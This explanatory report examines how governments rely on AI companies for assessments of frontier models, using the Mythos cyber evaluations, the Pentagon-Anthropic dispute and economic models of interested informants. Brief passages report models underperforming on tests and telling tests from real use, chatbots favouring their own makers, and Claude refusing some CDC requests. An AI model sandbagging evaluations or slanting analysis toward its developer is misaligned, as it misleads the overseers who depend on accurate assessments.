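# Government dependence on AI companies and the reliability of official assessments of AI progress

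## How governments find out what AI can do

To regulate artificial intelligence, buy it and prepare for its misuse, governments need to judge how capable AI systems are, how fast they are improving and how dangerous they have become. An *official assessment* is a judgement on any of these points that a government makes or adopts and then uses in its decisions. In April 2026, for example, British ministers judged that a new AI model had raised the threat from hackers, and wrote to business leaders asking them to strengthen their defences. In June the US government, with similar worries, asked OpenAI to restrict the release of a new model, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

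Such assessments mostly concern *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The frontier moves quickly. Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, was a frontier model in April 2026, and by June Anthropic had unveiled two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Private companies build nearly all frontier models, so their staff are normally the first to learn what a new one can do. Until the model goes on sale, everyone else learns this from the company or with its permission.

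### Why companies hold the evidence

Academia produced more notable machine-learning models than industry every year until 2014, according to *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024). For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 87 notable models from industry and one from academia. The count comes from a hand-picked list of models rather than a complete one, but the gap is far too wide for the selection to explain.

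Cost accounts for much of the change. Google spent less than $1,000 in 2017 on its first "transformer" model, the design behind today's language models, and almost $200 million on computing for Gemini Ultra in 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, growing about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Scientists ordinarily check a result by repeating it, but no university can repeat a training run of that size. In one week of 2024, Princeton announced a purchase of 300 of Nvidia's best AI chips and Meta announced that it would buy 350,000. A government might find the money, but it would also need the chips and the people.

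AI researchers have also moved to companies. In 2011, new PhDs in AI were as likely to choose academia as industry, but by 2020 nearly 70 percent went to companies. Klyman and colleagues put average pay at $113,000 for an American computer science professor and $335,000 for an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta. These figures describe universities, but ministries recruit from the same pool. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it would be very difficult and slow to bring a government up to the companies' level of competence (testimony on openparliament.ca).

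Krueger also said that until perhaps five years earlier, companies published most of their research and outside scientists broadly understood how the most advanced systems worked. Developers released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without the training code, Stanford HAI found, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to a commentary from Fudan University. Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, including security and the protection of trade secrets. Outsiders can still estimate a few of the missing numbers, such as the computing power behind a model, but not the abilities of a model they have never used. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies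 have stronger systems in-house than any they offer the public.

### One fact, from the training run to the minister

Claude Mythos Preview is an unusually well-documented example of how governments learn what an AI model can do. In this case, they learned that the model could, without human help, find and exploit software flaws that the software's makers did not know about.

Anthropic's staff saw early signs that the model was generally strong while they were still training it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the company, for the first time, held a 24-hour review before letting employees use an early version widely, because it wanted assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. At this stage, only the company has this information. Developers save several versions of a model during training and choose which to test and what to test for. If nobody tests for a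 dangerous ability, the company has no finding to pass on.

Anthropic opened Mythos to its own staff on 24 February 2026 and announced it publicly six weeks later, on 7 April. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define *internal deployment* as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that develops it. Anthropic states in a separate risk document that its employees used Mythos heavily for coding and for generating data. Customers and outside researchers can find problems in a product on sale, but they cannot examine a model that is only used internally. Kwon and Casper conclude that information about such a model comes out only when the company chooses to disclose it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) likewise finds policymakers ill-equipped to measure the risks of internal use. Company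 managers largely control how long a model is used internally before it is announced, though some new laws now require reports on internal use.

Meanwhile the company tests the model. An *evaluation* is any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as the 24-hour review. A *benchmark* is an evaluation that uses a fixed set of tasks to score and compare models. Anthropic used one called Cybench to measure Mythos's hacking skills. The results depend partly on whether testers switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, and on how much computing power they allow it. A model's behavior can also distort the results. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models underperformed on tests, and they warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even honest testers could miss a dangerous ability.

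The results then go into a *system card*, the document in which a company reports its own tests of a model at release. The people who write it and their managers decide what it contains. Mythos was the first model for which Anthropic published a card without putting the model on general sale. Under the company's earlier practice, such a model would have had no card. The Mythos card also covers tests by outside groups, whose results Anthropic included in its own overall judgement, adding another step between the tests and the reader. One day after publication, Anthropic corrected its account of one outside group's findings to match that group's latest report and removed a quotation it had credited to the wrong model.

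Companies also brief officials in private, so officials need not wait for the card. Before the limited release of Mythos, Anthropic told senior US officials about its full offensive and defensive capabilities, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*. The article's source was an unnamed Anthropic official, so the public account of the briefing also comes from the company. Chief executives speak to the government directly too. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* relays a report that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined a call with the government. Executives choose what to emphasize in a briefing, and officials may leave without a document that a specialist could examine later.

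Briefings are fast, however. On 7 April, the day of the announcement, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve gathered the heads of large banks to warn them about Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). No government had yet published a test of the model. Anthropic had given it to government organisations for testing, so the officials may have seen unpublished results, but outsiders cannot tell how far the warning was based on such results rather than on the company's own claims.

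Testing of that kind depends on *pre-release access*, permission for a government or outside body to test a model before the public can use it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a public body that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos while it was closed to the public. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment. The institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems, because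 its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

This step produced evidence that Anthropic did not write, and it is the strongest in the chain. But the company can delay or refuse access where no law requires it, and the results also depend on the testers' choices. The institute expects that Mythos would have scored higher with more computing power. A testing body's superiors can also keep its findings from the public. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (renamed CAISSI by November 2026), has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

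Advisers and ministers then described the result in their own words. The institute had called Mythos "a step up" over earlier models. On 15 April, *AI cyber threats*, an open letter from two ministers to business leaders (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), described it as "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model the institute had assessed. Six days later, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, a letter from the communications regulator Ofcom to operators of essential services (Black, 2026), said the institute had found the model "incrementally more capable". The published evaluation uses neither "substantially" nor "incrementally", and both letters leave out the warning about undefended networks.

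This probably did little harm. The ministers asked firms to install updates, keep backups and get basic security certification, which is sensible advice against a model shown to be capable of attacking weakly defended systems. A minister deciding whether to take a power station offline would have needed the missing sentence. In Washington the wording moved further from the original. By June David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, was saying that Anthropic's chief executive had come to the capital and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", in remarks that O'Brien quotes. The company's account had given equal weight to the model's use in defence.

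### Four tests of a reliable assessment

The Mythos case shows that an assessment can go wrong in several ways. An assessment is *accurate* if its claims are true of the model and conditions it describes. It is *complete* if it includes every known fact that could change the decision at hand. It is *timely* if it arrives before the decision and still describes the current model when the decision is made. It is *open to checking* if someone other than its author can see enough of the evidence to find a mistake.

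A hypothetical company, Larch, reports to a health ministry in June that its model completed 6 of 50 exercises in breaking into hospital networks. The number is correct, but Larch tested a version with safeguards, and its staff know that the same model completed 31 without them. The report is therefore accurate but incomplete, and seriously so if criminals can get around the safeguards. It is also out of date, because Larch ran the exercises in March and retrained the model in May. The ministry receives only the total, so it cannot discover any of this.

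Now suppose that Larch sends both results the day after the tests, along with a full record of every attempt, but that its scoring software has counted some failed break-ins as successes. The report is complete, timely and open to checking, but wrong. A ministry with competent staff could read the records and find the fault within days. Openness to checking differs from the other three qualities in that it lets someone else correct a report but does not itself make the report true.

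Real reports also go out of date and contain errors. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts when the AI Security Institute tested it in May 2026. The institute's April finding remained true of the version it had tested then, but after a month it was a poor guide to what Anthropic possessed. Anthropic (2026) had to correct the executive summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which listed the risk of the model acting against its developers' intentions as "low" instead of the "very low" given in the body. A busy official is most likely to read the summary. The error made the model look more dangerous than Anthropic believed it to be, which suggests it was an honest mistake.

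### The argument in five premises

The worry that dependence on AI companies makes official assessments unreliable, and that governments decide badly as a result, can be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. Governments get the decisive facts about AI from companies.
2. Companies' interests in what governments believe differ from the public's.
3. What companies send is therefore distorted or incomplete.
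4. Officials fail to correct it.
5. The resulting errors change decisions.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If officials reliably catch the distortions, or would have made the same decisions with better information, dependence may still be uncomfortable but does not have the effect critics fear.

The Mythos case only partly supports the first premise. British testers produced their own figures, but they could test the model only because Anthropic gave them access. The "therefore" in the third premise also needs evidence, because a company with a motive to mislead may hold back for fear of the law, its customers or its own staff. Its motives may also conflict. Anthropic volunteered the news that its model was dangerous, and in June the Commerce Department effectively banned the successor, Mythos 5, for two weeks. But the same news also advertised the product. In April,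 senior officials were already urging Wall Street banks to use Mythos to search their own systems for weaknesses.

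## What it means for a government to depend on AI companies

Governments also use the models they have to judge. In April 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the United States, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. A few weeks earlier, the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had formally declared Anthropic a risk to national security.

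A government *depends* on a company, or a small group of companies, when it cannot do a task acceptably in the time it has without them. Most government purchases do not create dependence. A ministry that buys its chairs from one firm could buy them from another next month. But an ordinary purchase can create dependence when time is short. If an agency needs a year to replace its software, it depends on the supplier in a war that starts tomorrow. A government can also depend on a company from which it buys nothing. The UK's AI Security Institute needed Anthropic's permission to test Mythos, whether or not any British ministry was a customer.

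Governments can depend on AI companies for technology, facts about AI, analysis done with the companies' models, and advice from their staff. Three questions help to judge how serious each dependence is: whether there is a substitute, how long switching would take, and whether the government could notice bad service. The table gives rough answers.

| What the government needs | Substitute | Time to switch | Would it notice bad service? |
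|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Another company's model | Days to months, depending on how many systems use the model | Outages and refusals, yes; hidden flaws only by testing |
| Facts about AI | The government's own tests | Days or weeks with access to the model; years to build a testing body | Some errors, but rarely an omission |
| Analysis | A different model, or staff working without one | Minutes, if staff have kept the skill | Only if someone repeats the work |
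| Advice | Academics and civil servants | Weeks to appoint them, years to train them | Often if the advice is public, seldom if it is private |

The last column matters most for official assessments because a government may never find out that a briefing was slanted, whereas it will know if it loses a supplier and can look for another.

### Technology: the Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which recounts the dispute that followed. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that Claude was the only AI model approved for classified settings until early 2026. It mostly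 turned large amounts of raw information into readable summaries. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it worked like a chatbot on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official objected that both categories had large grey areas. The official said the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier or have Claude unexpectedly block one.

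Anthropic based its position partly on facts about its own product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the company based its proposed limits on its understanding of how its models behave and fail. The Pentagon was therefore getting both the tool and a judgement of the tool's weaknesses from the same company, during a contract negotiation. It could check that judgement, because the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. In this respect, a large customer knows more than a government that only reads system cards.

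Pentagon leaders say they realised in January 2026 how much they depended on an AI company. After the American raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir, the defence software company hosting Claude on military networks, whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic called the question routine. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of Pentagon technology, took it as a warning that the model might fail or refuse an instruction in the next operation. He went to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and he told a podcast that the leadership realised it was "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

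On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude as either a danger or a necessity. Hegseth also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. There were many on the market, but not yet on the Pentagon's classified networks.

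Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the company's designation as a supply-chain risk, which the law he used defines as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. He went further and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

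The Pentagon made its written case in a four-page memorandum, in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The California court found no technical basis for this. An installed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. The two restrictions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Refusals were a real but visible problem. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. The Pentagon's greater risk was losing access to Anthropic's next model, because an installed model keeps working but soon falls behind in an industry where, as Michael put it, the leader may change every month.

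Agencies differed greatly in how quickly they could stop using Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury removed it from its systems within a week. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work by 10 September, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, about seven months after the order, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the model itself is simple. Rebuilding the connections to other software, getting security approval and retraining staff take much longer. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

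The change went well, according to the two available accounts. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says it did not hamper operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*), and Michael says soldiers like the newer ChatGPT much better. But Sankar's company sells the system, and Michael wrote the memorandum against Anthropic.

### Why the NSA kept the model

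The NSA had fewer alternatives than the rest of the Pentagon because of its hardware. Intelligence agencies lacked enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, while Mythos could run on older ones, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. That reportedly made Mythos the only short-term option for the agency's classified networks. The White House approved $9 billion for new chips, subject to the agreement of Congress, but getting them would take time.

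Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly approved the arrangement in person. The contract, then nearing completion, barred the model from processing Americans' data and omitted the "any lawful use" clause that had led the Pentagon to break with Anthropic. If the report is right, the government needed Anthropic and accepted much of what it had punished the company for requesting.

Other agencies wanted the model too. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* said that "every agency except War wants to" use Anthropic, referring to the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name. The official gave the example of the Department of Energy, which worries about Chinese attacks on the power grid. By late April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation, according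 to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies were still waiting for clear instructions in June.

The government then cut off its own supply when, on 12 June, the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. Some NSA analysts learned a week later that they were losing Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), though the agency may have kept earlier versions. Neither Anthropic nor a rival had planned this interruption, and a second supplier would have protected the NSA only if that supplier's model ran on the NSA's chips.

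On 27 August the California court ruled that the designation and the wider ban were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but confirmed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore continue to exclude Claude from its work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,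 expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The administration remains divided. A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in September despite comments by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to Curi's *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026).

The dispute gives only mixed support to the idea that dependence makes officials go easy on a company. The Pentagon acted against its most important AI supplier in the week a war began, which a customer with no alternative would be unlikely to do. The NSA's contract, however, supports the idea. The dispute also suggests that official assessments can be wrong without a company's influence. The government's claim that Anthropic is a supply-chain risk was itself an official assessment, and if the California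 court is right, the government made that error on its own, while the company's account of the same point was accurate.

### Cheap deals and lock-in

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which makes purchases for the federal government, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each offer agencies access to their AI tools for $1. Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, argues that such prices lead agencies to adopt the tools faster and on a larger scale, until the government relies on two private companies whenever something breaks. Economists call this *lock-in*, when leaving a supplier costs so much that the customer stays even if a better product is available.

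The worry has a precedent in an offer that Microsoft made to US federal agencies in 2021, after the White House asked technology companies for help with cybersecurity. Microsoft gave agencies upgraded security products free for a limited time and sent consultants to install them. In November 2024, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published an investigation by Renee Dudley in which former Microsoft employees said the offer effectively locked the agencies in, because switching to a competitor after the free period would be costly and cumbersome. Microsoft said it had only wanted to meet an urgent government request to improve security.

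Trump's order of February 2026 showed that the $1 deals had not had the same effect on most civilian agencies. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service the same day, and several other agencies followed within a week. Some agencies found this harder than others. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that involved Claude. Still, half a year of cheap access had not made the product indispensable, although five years might have.

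The Pentagon, which had a much larger contract, was the customer that struggled to leave. Michael acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" there, and said that other AI companies had been less aggressive in providing engineers to work alongside government staff. Those engineers resemble Microsoft's consultants. The two cases suggest that installing a product locks the customer in, and that a low price matters mainly because it gets the installation started. An auditor looking for lock-in would therefore learn more from a list of the systems built around a model than from the model's licence fee.

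### Analysis done with the companies' models

Officials increasingly use AI to write and check their work. One told Vincent of an order that subordinates put every product through AI at least once before submitting it, partly so that they would learn to use it. The government can thus depend on a model for part of its thinking, including its thinking about AI. For example, an analyst might ask Claude to summarise twenty reports on the dangers of Anthropic's newest model.

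Replacing the model is easy here, and the Pentagon now has several. Detecting a bad summary is much harder than detecting a refusal, because a reader who has not seen the twenty reports cannot tell what the summary leaves out. Kahn, who studies the human tendency to trust machines too much, told Scientific American that switching models can temporarily increase the danger. Users who have learned Claude's typical mistakes will keep looking for those while the new model makes different ones. Checking also takes time. Edwards cites a finding by the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, that federal workers often have to correct AI mistakes on top of their ordinary duties.

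A model might also favour the company that built it. Steven Lehr, Mary Cipperman and Mahzarin Banaji tested this in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025). In word-association tasks, widely used chatbots overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than with those of competitors. The effect vanished when the researchers used the programming interface for software developers, apparently because the models often could not identify themselves there. When the researchers told a model that it was a different one, its preference shifted to match the assigned identity.

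That is good evidence that such a bias exists, and it suggests that hiding the model's identity from it would be an easy remedy. It is weaker evidence about government work, because associating "Anthropic" with pleasant words is very different from omitting a damaging finding from an intelligence summary, and government versions of the models may behave differently from the public ones. The Pentagon's tests before deployment compare a model's answers with human responses and other baselines. Testers could also check for this bias directly by giving models from three companies the same reports about one of those companies and comparing the summaries.

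It is harder to establish how much AI-written analysis reaches senior officials unchecked. The conference remarks Vincent collected show that some managers demand such analysis, but not how often it changes a conclusion.

### Advice from company people

Governments often get technical advice from people with a stake in the answer. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which David Sacks co-leads, is an important case because its tasks include a report on the risks of AI. The initial members Trump announced in March 2026 include Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta; Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google; Larry Ellison of Oracle, which rents out computing power for AI; Jensen Huang and Lisa Su, who run the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD; and the technology investor Marc Andreessen. Most of the others are also executives or investors, with exceptions such as the physicist John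 Martinis, a Nobel laureate.

The council members named in March include people from Meta and Google, which build frontier models, and from Nvidia, AMD and Oracle, which earn more when other companies build larger ones. A report recommending slower AI development would cost most of these members money. None of the people named runs OpenAI or Anthropic, so the council does not speak only for the companies that say the most about their own models.

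By the definition above, this is hardly dependence. The United States has many AI researchers in universities, and a president could appoint a dozen of them within weeks. They would know less than company staff about unreleased models, but Zuckerberg does not know about Anthropic's unreleased models either. Trump chose industry advisers when others were available, and whether such choices amount to capture is a separate question. Dependence is more plausible lower in government, in a ministry that has no specialist and asks a company to explain a test result. Krueger warned the Canadian parliament that governments would be slow to match the companies' competence, and that warning applies to such ministries.

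When a report is published, readers can at least consider its named authors' interests when deciding how much to trust it, and outside experts can respond to it, but neither is possible with a private conversation.

### The case for closer ties

Many officials think that the greater danger is using too little AI, and much in the cases above supports them.

AI companies also depend on governments. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, and in June a single Commerce Department order took its two newest products off the market. A company that misled the government would therefore run a serious risk. But having power over a company doesn't mean the government understands its products. The government's concern about Fable 5, one of the products removed, began with a report from researchers at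 another company, Amazon, who had found a way around the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's account in AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

Amazon's researchers exposed the flaw even though Amazon is Anthropic's main supplier of computing power, which also supports the case for relying on competition. Direct rivals have even more reason to find fault with one another's models. Competition has also improved the Pentagon's position as a buyer, because OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI now supply its classified networks and users can compare them. "I need redundancy," Michael said in March, and he later called reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic.

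Competition helps a government less when all its suppliers face the same pressures. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms but, after a backlash from the public and its own staff, added surveillance limits like those Anthropic had wanted. Rivals will also expose one company's weak safeguards more readily than a weakness they all share. If every leading company overstates how well its tests detect dangerous behaviour, none gains much by saying so first.

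The most persuasive argument is that people who know AI only from a restricted government chatbot are likely to underestimate it, and some of them write official assessments. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account produced as much work as four hours on government systems, where staff could not build agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) or connect the AI to their email. Officials could underestimate AI in this way even if company reports were accurate, and a better system card might not correct the error, because readers tend to trust their own experience.

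By using AI models, governments can also gather evidence that does not come from the companies. NSA staff tested Mythos against the agency's own networks in controlled exercises and learned what it could do against real systems, which the AI Security Institute's simulations could not show. In June Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later told an editor at The Economist that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was part of an authorised security test. Officials might have caught the confusion sooner if more of them had experience with the model.

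Everyday use reveals less about rare failures, and nothing about models that companies have not released. It also creates the kind of dependence that took the Pentagon seven months to undo. But a government can learn from a model without rebuilding its systems around it. A small team could use every leading model for real work, with the same features that private customers get, while the rest of the government keeps its software easy to move between suppliers.

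## How much an interested informant can be believed

Governments still have to ask the companies for facts about unreleased models. Officials usually know that a company has an interest in its answer, and they can allow for it. In the early 1980s economists began to work out how much a listener can learn from an informant with such an interest. They assumed that both sides reason faultlessly about each other's motives, so their results show how much careful officials could learn, and busy officials may learn less.

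### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. An example is a company's private assurance that its next model will be far better at research. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an interested speaker will reveal only which of several ranges contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof but confirmed the theorem.

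Suppose Larch, the hypothetical company that reported its hacking tests to a health ministry, now hopes to sell the ministry a model. Only Larch knows how capable the model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ministry considers every value equally likely. The ministry's loss is the square of the error in its estimate. Larch wants the estimate to exceed the true value by *b*, its bias, and its loss is the square of the estimate's distance from that target.

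Suppose Larch wants the ministry's estimate to be 0.05 above the truth, so *b* is 0.05. If the ministry believed exact figures, Larch would report 0.55 when the truth was 0.50. If the ministry learned to subtract 0.05, Larch would report 0.60, and so on, so the ministry can never trust an exact figure. It can trust rough statements, because exaggerating them would raise its estimate by more than Larch wants.

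To find the ranges, consider a truth *t* on the border between two of them. Larch must be indifferent there, so its target, *t* + *b*, must lie halfway between the two estimates that the ministry might form. The ministry's best estimate is the middle of each range. If the lower range has length *L* and the upper one length *M*, the estimates are *t* − *L*/2 and *t* + *M*/2, and the point halfway between them is *t* + (*M* − *L*)/4. Each range must therefore be 4*b* longer than the one below it. The lengths of *N* ranges add up to 1, which leaves room for the lowest range only if

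2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With *b* at 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so Larch can send three.

| Larch's message | What it means | Ministry's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

If the truth is 0.40, Larch wants an estimate of 0.45. The middle message, which is the honest one, produces 0.30, and the high message produces 0.73. Larch does better by being honest because 0.30 is closer to 0.45. High claims are the vaguest because Larch is tempted to make them falsely. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) works through the reverse case, where the sender wants a lower estimate and low claims are the vaguest. If Larch were playing down a danger with the same bias, "low" would cover every value up to 0.53.

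The amount of information Larch can convey falls quickly as its bias grows. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) shows that four messages are possible only if the bias is below 1/24, three only if it is below 1/12, and two only if it is below 1/4. At *b* = 0.05, the three messages reduce the ministry's average squared error by about four fifths. At 0.2, Larch can say only whether the model is in the bottom tenth of the scale, which reduces the error by about a quarter. At 0.25, the bias is not below the limit for two messages, so Larch conveys nothing and the ministry keeps its original estimate of 0.5.

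These numbers of messages are maximums. If the ministry ignores everything Larch says, Larch has no reason to say anything meaningful, so the ministry is right to ignore it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the same model to test the honesty of AI advisers, therefore treats the number of messages as a maximum.

In this model, a company's interests make its reports less detailed but don't mislead officials on average. Each of the ministry's three estimates is the correct average for its range. These estimates may be good enough for choosing between suppliers. But if the ministry needs emergency measures for any model above 0.9, "high" is too imprecise, since it also covers a model at 0.5.

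The result also depends on Larch wanting to exaggerate only by a limited amount. A company that always wanted the highest possible estimate would send the highest message whatever the truth was. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies informants of this kind and notes that cheap talk from them has no influence. Officials dealing with such a company could learn only from evidence.

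### Why silence looks like bad news

A company can withhold evidence but cannot easily falsify it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are inside and may stay silent but cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three".

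The same reasoning applies to tests. Suppose that Larch has scored its model's safeguards from 0, useless, to 1, perfect, and that the ministry knows Larch has a score. If the ministry treated silence as a sign of an average score, 0.5, Larch would publish anything higher. The ministry would then realise that silence means a score below 0.5, and lower its estimate to 0.25. Larch would now publish a score of 0.4 too, because it is higher than the ministry would otherwise assume. The ministry's estimate falls again, to 0.125, and the process continues until Larch gains nothing by hiding any score. Economists call this *unravelling*.

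Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for "persuasion games", and gave a regulated firm facing its regulator as one example. If unravelling worked perfectly, a government would need a law against lying but none requiring disclosure. Grossman wrote partly in response to proposals for disclosure laws, and his result is still a good argument against assuming that a new rule is needed whenever a firm withholds information.

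The argument applies only to claims that someone can easily check. Grossman contrasts a claim about the number of oranges in a box with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. The ministry can check the claim that "the model completed 6 of 50 exercises" if it can inspect the records, but "the model is safe" is more like the doctor's boast.

Grossman suggests that a seller who cannot prove a product's quality can signal it with a warranty. A maker of reliable cars could offer to pay for breakdowns at little cost, so a buyer should suspect a carmaker that refuses. An AI company could similarly accept liability for damage that its model causes. Accepting liability would be informative about ordinary failures, such as faulty code, but much less so about a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company, because it could not pay.

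Milgrom also showed that when the listener can absorb only some of the facts, the seller reports the most favourable ones. If Larch runs 40 independent tests with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best five will average about 0.93, although the average of all 40 is 0.5. Careful officials would know that they were seeing the best five and that no other score was higher than the lowest of these, but not how much lower the rest were. If they chose five tests themselves, at random, they would get a fair sample with no extra reading.

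### When the company may have nothing to show

A buyer knows that an apple seller can count apples, but a ministry may not know whether Larch ever tested its safeguards. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not hurt the firm's future earnings. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2022) explain in *The Kind of Silence* that investors in Dye's model cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, so unravelling stops partway.

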